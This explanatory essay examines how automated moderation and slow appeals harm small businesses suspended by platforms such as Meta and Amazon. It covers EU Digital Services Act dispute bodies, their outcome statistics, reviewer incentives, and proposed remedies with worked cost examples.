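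Jasmine Ault of Toronto, who used social media to attract consulting clients, lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September 2026 and could reach only AI chatbots, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*. Meta closed her appeal within minutes. She then paid $14.99 for a subscription she believed included human support, but got another chatbot, which told her she had reached her support limit. Meta hasn't said which rule she allegedly broke, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the ban was wrong.

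Camille Hanson and her husband, who have nearly a million followers, run an English-teaching business from Portugal. In March 2026, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud, and a week after she appealed, it told her she couldn't ask for another review. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes the appeal as automated. Also in March, Meta said it would give AI a larger part in judging accounts and handling appeals, and it later laid off some of the people who did that work. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for human review.

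Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. Its spokesman said older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about, including Hanson's. The company had already said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was starting to deploy more advanced AI systems.

The 13% figure may well be accurate, but it doesn't show that software should decide appeals, because an appeal helps only if the second decision can differ from the first. Suppose a system wrongly suspends 100 sellers. A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the system's errors, would reinstate about 90 of them. Running the same system again on the same data would reinstate almost none, however accurate it is on average. A different model that looked at new evidence, such as a supplier's invoice, could do much better. A human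 reviewer who can see only the risk score would do no better than the original system.

The DSA bars platforms from deciding complaints by software alone, which should protect the Hansons because they live in the EU. But the rule requires "the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", so a company could argue that one employee can oversee software deciding thousands of complaints a day.

### The owner's story of a 155-day ban

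*Small Business Takes On Meta*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the Santa Monica Daily Press, gives the owner's side of a dispute between Meta and a small online shop that sells stickers of people's pets. The owner wrote under a pseudonym for fear that Meta would retaliate.

The owner's business partner had set up their advertising account with an AI tool that fills in web forms. A few days later, Meta restricted the business for "automation-related activity". The owners sent in their company registration, a tax letter, identification, a seller's permit and screenshots of real orders. After four days of chatting and three hours on hold, they reached an employee who said the system had detected the violation and no human had been involved. She couldn't look into it herself. Meta rejected the appeal nine days after they filed it. The next employee had no record of the case and said the account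 was gone for good, but Meta restored it after 155 days.

By the owner's own account, Meta's software was right about the automation, so the suspension may not have been wrong. Meta has good reason to look for automated sign-ups, because fraud rings use them to open accounts in bulk. But the company registration and the orders were evidence that the shop was real. None of the employees the owner describes could weigh that evidence, so it made no difference for five months.

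### Dispute settlement in the EU

People in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. Article 21 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, lets users choose any body that a national regulator has certified, and pay nothing or a nominal fee. Disputes can cover a removed post, a suspended account or a creator's loss of the right to earn money. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for highly complex cases. A decision within the deadline could still come too late for a shop with $15,000.

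Under Article 21, these bodies also can't impose a binding settlement. An earlier draft would have made some of their decisions binding, and a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2021), a constitutional law website, objected that this would create "quasi-courts" incompatible with European law. Under the final text, both sides only have to engage in good faith, and the user can still go to court. According to the same commentary, courts often grant quick preliminary orders, at a financial risk of €3,000 to €5,000. For the example shop, €5,000 is about three weeks' income, so suing might be worth it, but a business that sells pet stickers in its owners' spare time would probably give up.

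Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is the main source of figures on suspended accounts. It handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It began accepting requests to review account suspensions in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 by March 2026. More than 5,000 were within its scope. It decided fewer than 150 after seeing the content, and overturned 35% of those suspensions. At most about 50 of the 14,000 requests therefore led to a suspension being overturned after a review of the content.

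In nearly all the other suspension cases that Appeals Centre Europe closed, the platform sent nothing useful. The centre waits 30 days for the content and can then decide by default in the user's favour. It made 7,378 default decisions across all kinds of dispute, or 72% of its decisions for the year. Decisions took 65 days on average.

Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile. In October 2025, YouTube said that the body lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube and the body have since signed a data-sharing agreement.

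Part of the problem may be that Appeals Centre Europe asks for the last post that broke the rules. Platforms had suspended most of these accounts under their rules on accounts, though, and a suspension based on a risk score or a link to another account may not involve such a post. The centre also can't take cases about hacked accounts or child abuse material, so a European business facing the same accusation as Archer would get no help there.

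A default win may change nothing, because the platform doesn't have to obey it. Nobody has reviewed the evidence, so the decision also gives the platform no reason to think it made a mistake. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't get consistent data on what platforms do after its decisions. Platforms do carry out some decisions that are based on the evidence. A Romanian TikTok user complained in March 2025 about a suspension for hate speech, and TikTok sent Appeals Centre Europe the post in May. Appeals Centre Europe found that the post broke no rule, and TikTok carried out the decision.

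Default decisions also make platforms look worse than the evidence supports. Appeals Centre Europe sided with users in 88% of all its decisions, but in 59% of those where it saw the content and only 35% of those about suspensions. Maynard found that 85.5% of the out-of-court decisions that very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025 went against them, and many of those were presumably defaults too.

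### Other settlement bodies

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the reports of five dispute settlement bodies. Some of the researchers work for User Rights in Berlin, one of the five, and the rest work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth. But their figures on what happens after a decision are the best available.

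| Body | Results for users | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe, Ireland | 59% won where it saw the content | No consistent data |
| User Rights, Germany | 84.4% won | Users got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases, 53% of LinkedIn cases and under 7% of Meta cases |
| Central European Appeals Hub, Slovakia | Platforms backed down early in 16 of 165 cases | Hard to track |
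| RTR, Austria | Number of final decisions not reported | Platforms' complex sign-up process hindered about 44% of admissible cases |
| OPVT, Hungary | Most often recommended lifting the restriction | Not reported |

Although the same law applies to TikTok and Meta, their results differ greatly. Their cases may also differ, but a gap this large suggests that results depend mainly on whether the platform cooperates.

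User Rights also lets the platform reverse its decision at the start, after reading the user's explanation. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases. One platform reversed its decision in more than half of its cases and another in about 2%. This is probably the most useful part of the system for a business, because the platform corrects the mistake itself and the business doesn't have to wait for a ruling that the platform might ignore.

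Sellers on marketplaces need a different dispute settlement body. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine, including ADROIT in Malta, which covers online shopping and business marketplaces. ADROIT isn't among the five bodies that Eder and colleagues compare, so their figures don't measure how often a suspended Amazon seller wins or gets her shop back.

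People also often complain about platforms' explanations. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), received more than 2,000 complaints about possible DSA breaches in 2025. Most were about inadequate reasons for platforms' decisions or hard-to-use systems for reporting illegal content.

### The cost of proving innocence

Even a seller who knows the accusation may find it costs too much to disprove. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people with experience as merchants and 13 with experience on the platforms' side about buyers who use AI to fake pictures of damaged goods. These disputes were over refunds, not suspensions, but the merchants also had to prove that they had done nothing wrong.

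Twelve of the 17 merchants said that gathering evidence took them far more effort than making a claim took the buyer. One fruit seller, who earned about one yuan (roughly $0.14) on an order, said that reporting a single customer took too much labour to be worth it. Another merchant filmed every shipment, because the platform would reject a false claim only on very strong evidence. Merchants who rely on video have to film every order, since they can't film a parcel after the buyer complains. If filming costs 0.2 yuan per order, the fruit seller would lose about a fifth of her profit, even on orders that nobody disputes.

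A suspended seller stands to lose much more than one order and will spend more to win. But many suspensions start with small complaints that weren't worth fighting one at a time. One merchant said slow replies to buyers lowered the shop's score and led the platform to restrict it. Another said that once a platform had paid the buyer and closed the case, it was very hard to get the money back, even if the returned goods showed the claim was false. A seller who sensibly gives up on ten one-yuan disputes may end up with a record that looks like ten proven offences.

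AI also makes honest sellers' documents less convincing. In the earlier example, 90% of honest sellers and 10% of bad ones could send an invoice that looked genuine, which made the invoice strong evidence. If AI lets 90% of the bad ones produce one too, the invoice no longer helps the platform tell them apart. The platform would then have to confirm the purchase with the supplier directly, a check that takes longer but is much harder to fake.

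### Why a reviewer might say no

The people who decide appeals may have an incentive to refuse them. Modern Retail, citing The Verge, reported in 2020 that if Amazon suspends a reinstated account again, this "counts against" the contractor who reinstated it. The report mentions no matching penalty for a contractor who keeps an honest seller suspended.

In the cost formula, such a contractor is penalized for missing a bad actor but not for a wrong suspension, so his best threshold is zero, which means rejecting any appeal he has the slightest doubt about. These reports are six years old, and Amazon may have changed the system since. A fair scorecard would also check a random sample of rejected appeals and count how many came from honest sellers.

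Pressure to work quickly can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues spoke to a platform worker who would lose a bonus for responding too slowly, and another who got no reward for spotting fraud. In those cases the incentives favoured buyers, but on a suspension appeal the quickest response is usually a standard rejection.

Bad incentives and long waits also create a market for corruption. In September 2020, US prosecutors charged six consultants and former Amazon employees over deals with sellers. Honest sellers may be tempted to pay such people if the official appeal fails, but fraudsters can afford to do so more often.

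### Too many appeals

YouTube issued 1.5 million penalties for unfounded complaints in half a year, which suggests that pointless appeals are a real problem for platforms. If a thorough check costs $300, as assumed earlier, checking all 7.0 million complaints that YouTube received in the EU in that time would cost $2.1 billion, and no platform will check complaints about deleted comments that thoroughly.

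YouTube's figure is also odd, because the DSA reserves these penalties for people who frequently file unfounded complaints. Even if every complaint came from somebody YouTube penalised, there were fewer than five complaints for each penalty. YouTube either counts penalties in an unusual way, leaves blocked complaints out of its total, or sets a very low bar for "frequently".

Most of these complaints can't have been about livelihoods. If one in 1,000 came from someone who had lost an account that earned money, checking those cases thoroughly would cost about $2.1 million, which YouTube could easily afford. The number of appeals is a good reason to sort them, so that a business that lost its account gets more than the few seconds given to a deleted comment.

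### Four ways to limit the damage

The most reliable remedy is to review the evidence before the suspension takes effect. In the first section's example, the system flagged 9,000 bad actors and 4,950 honest sellers. Suppose the platform takes two days to check each account, while each bad actor keeps taking $500 a day. Suppose also that reviewers clear 80% of the honest sellers and 10% of the bad actors. The checks cost about $4 million, and the bad actors do about $17 million of harm, mostly because reviewers cleared some of them by mistake. But 3,960 honest sellers avoid a suspension, and if each would have lost 65 days, that saves them about $97 million. The result would be very different for shops that sell dangerous goods, because two days is too long to leave them open.

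A platform can reduce the harm from suspensions without hiring anyone by deciding the urgent appeals first. Suppose 100 appeals arrive together and the staff can decide ten a day. Ten come from sellers who each lose $250 a day, and 90 from people who each lose $5. If the platform takes the appeals in random order, the account holders lose about $16,000 in total. If it takes the ten sellers first, the total falls to about $5,000, and the other 90 people wait only half a day longer on average.

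The platform could avoid putting the largest companies first if it ranked sellers by how many weeks they could survive without the account, though it would have to check some of their claims. Paid support, which in effect sells a place at the front of the queue, is worse. It gives the platform a reason to keep the ordinary queue slow, and the sellers who most need help may have no income to pay for it.

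A deadline works only if the platform faces a consequence for missing it. Automatic reinstatement would give the platform a strong reason to answer, but would also reopen some fraudulent shops. Holding payouts would limit the harm from those shops. With the earlier figures, an honest shop loses $2,000 if it reopens for ten days with its payouts on hold, compared with $3,750 if it stays suspended. A fraudulent shop does $1,500 of harm under the same hold. Reopening therefore costs less if the chance that the seller is fraudulent is below about 54%.

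About 65% of the flagged accounts in the first section were bad, so reopening every account when the platform misses a deadline would do more harm than good. But only 31% of the sellers who sent a genuine-looking invoice in the earlier example were bad. The deadline should therefore run from when the seller sends the evidence the platform asked for, so that a fraud ring couldn't get 50 shops reopened just by filing 50 appeals without evidence. Regulators would still need to check a sample of rejections, because platforms could meet the deadline most easily by rejecting appeals.

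Reinstatement doesn't return the income lost during a suspension. When a user wins under Article 21, the platform has to reimburse the reasonable expenses of the dispute, but not lost sales. If it had to pay the example shop $375 for each day of a wrong suspension, a 65-day delay would cost it more than $24,000, compared with $300 for a review on the first day. Back payment would come too late for a business that had already closed, so it works best alongside a fast appeal. At a minimum, a platform could refund storage fees and restore the shop's place in the search results.

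Only the first of these remedies helps a seller who never appeals. When one appeal exposes a faulty rule, the platform should look for everyone else the rule affected and reinstate them without waiting for them to appeal. According to SmarterArticles, Meta has disclosed that a bug briefly more than doubled its wrong removals in late 2025. A company that can trace errors to a bug can usually identify the affected accounts too.

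### Testing the remedies

The DSA already requires platforms to publish how many disputes went to outside bodies, how they were resolved, the median time they took and the share of decisions the platform carried out. These figures would be much more useful if platforms also counted the days until a suspended account was working again. A median may also fail to show how long the slowest cases take. If 51 sellers regain their accounts in three days and 49 wait six months, the median is three days.

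To compare remedies, a platform could randomly assign sellers' appeals to the usual process, a faster human review, or a conditional reopening after a missed deadline. Six months later, it would check how many shops were still trading, how much they had lost and how many had cheated buyers. If faster review raised the share still trading from 60% to 70%, about 350 honest sellers per group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

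A separate test could show whether software should decide appeals. The platform could give the same 1,000 cases to the software and to people who didn't know its answers, then investigate every case where they disagreed and a sample of those where they agreed. If the software is better at finding its own mistakes than people are, Meta would have a much stronger answer to the 60,000 people who signed the petition.
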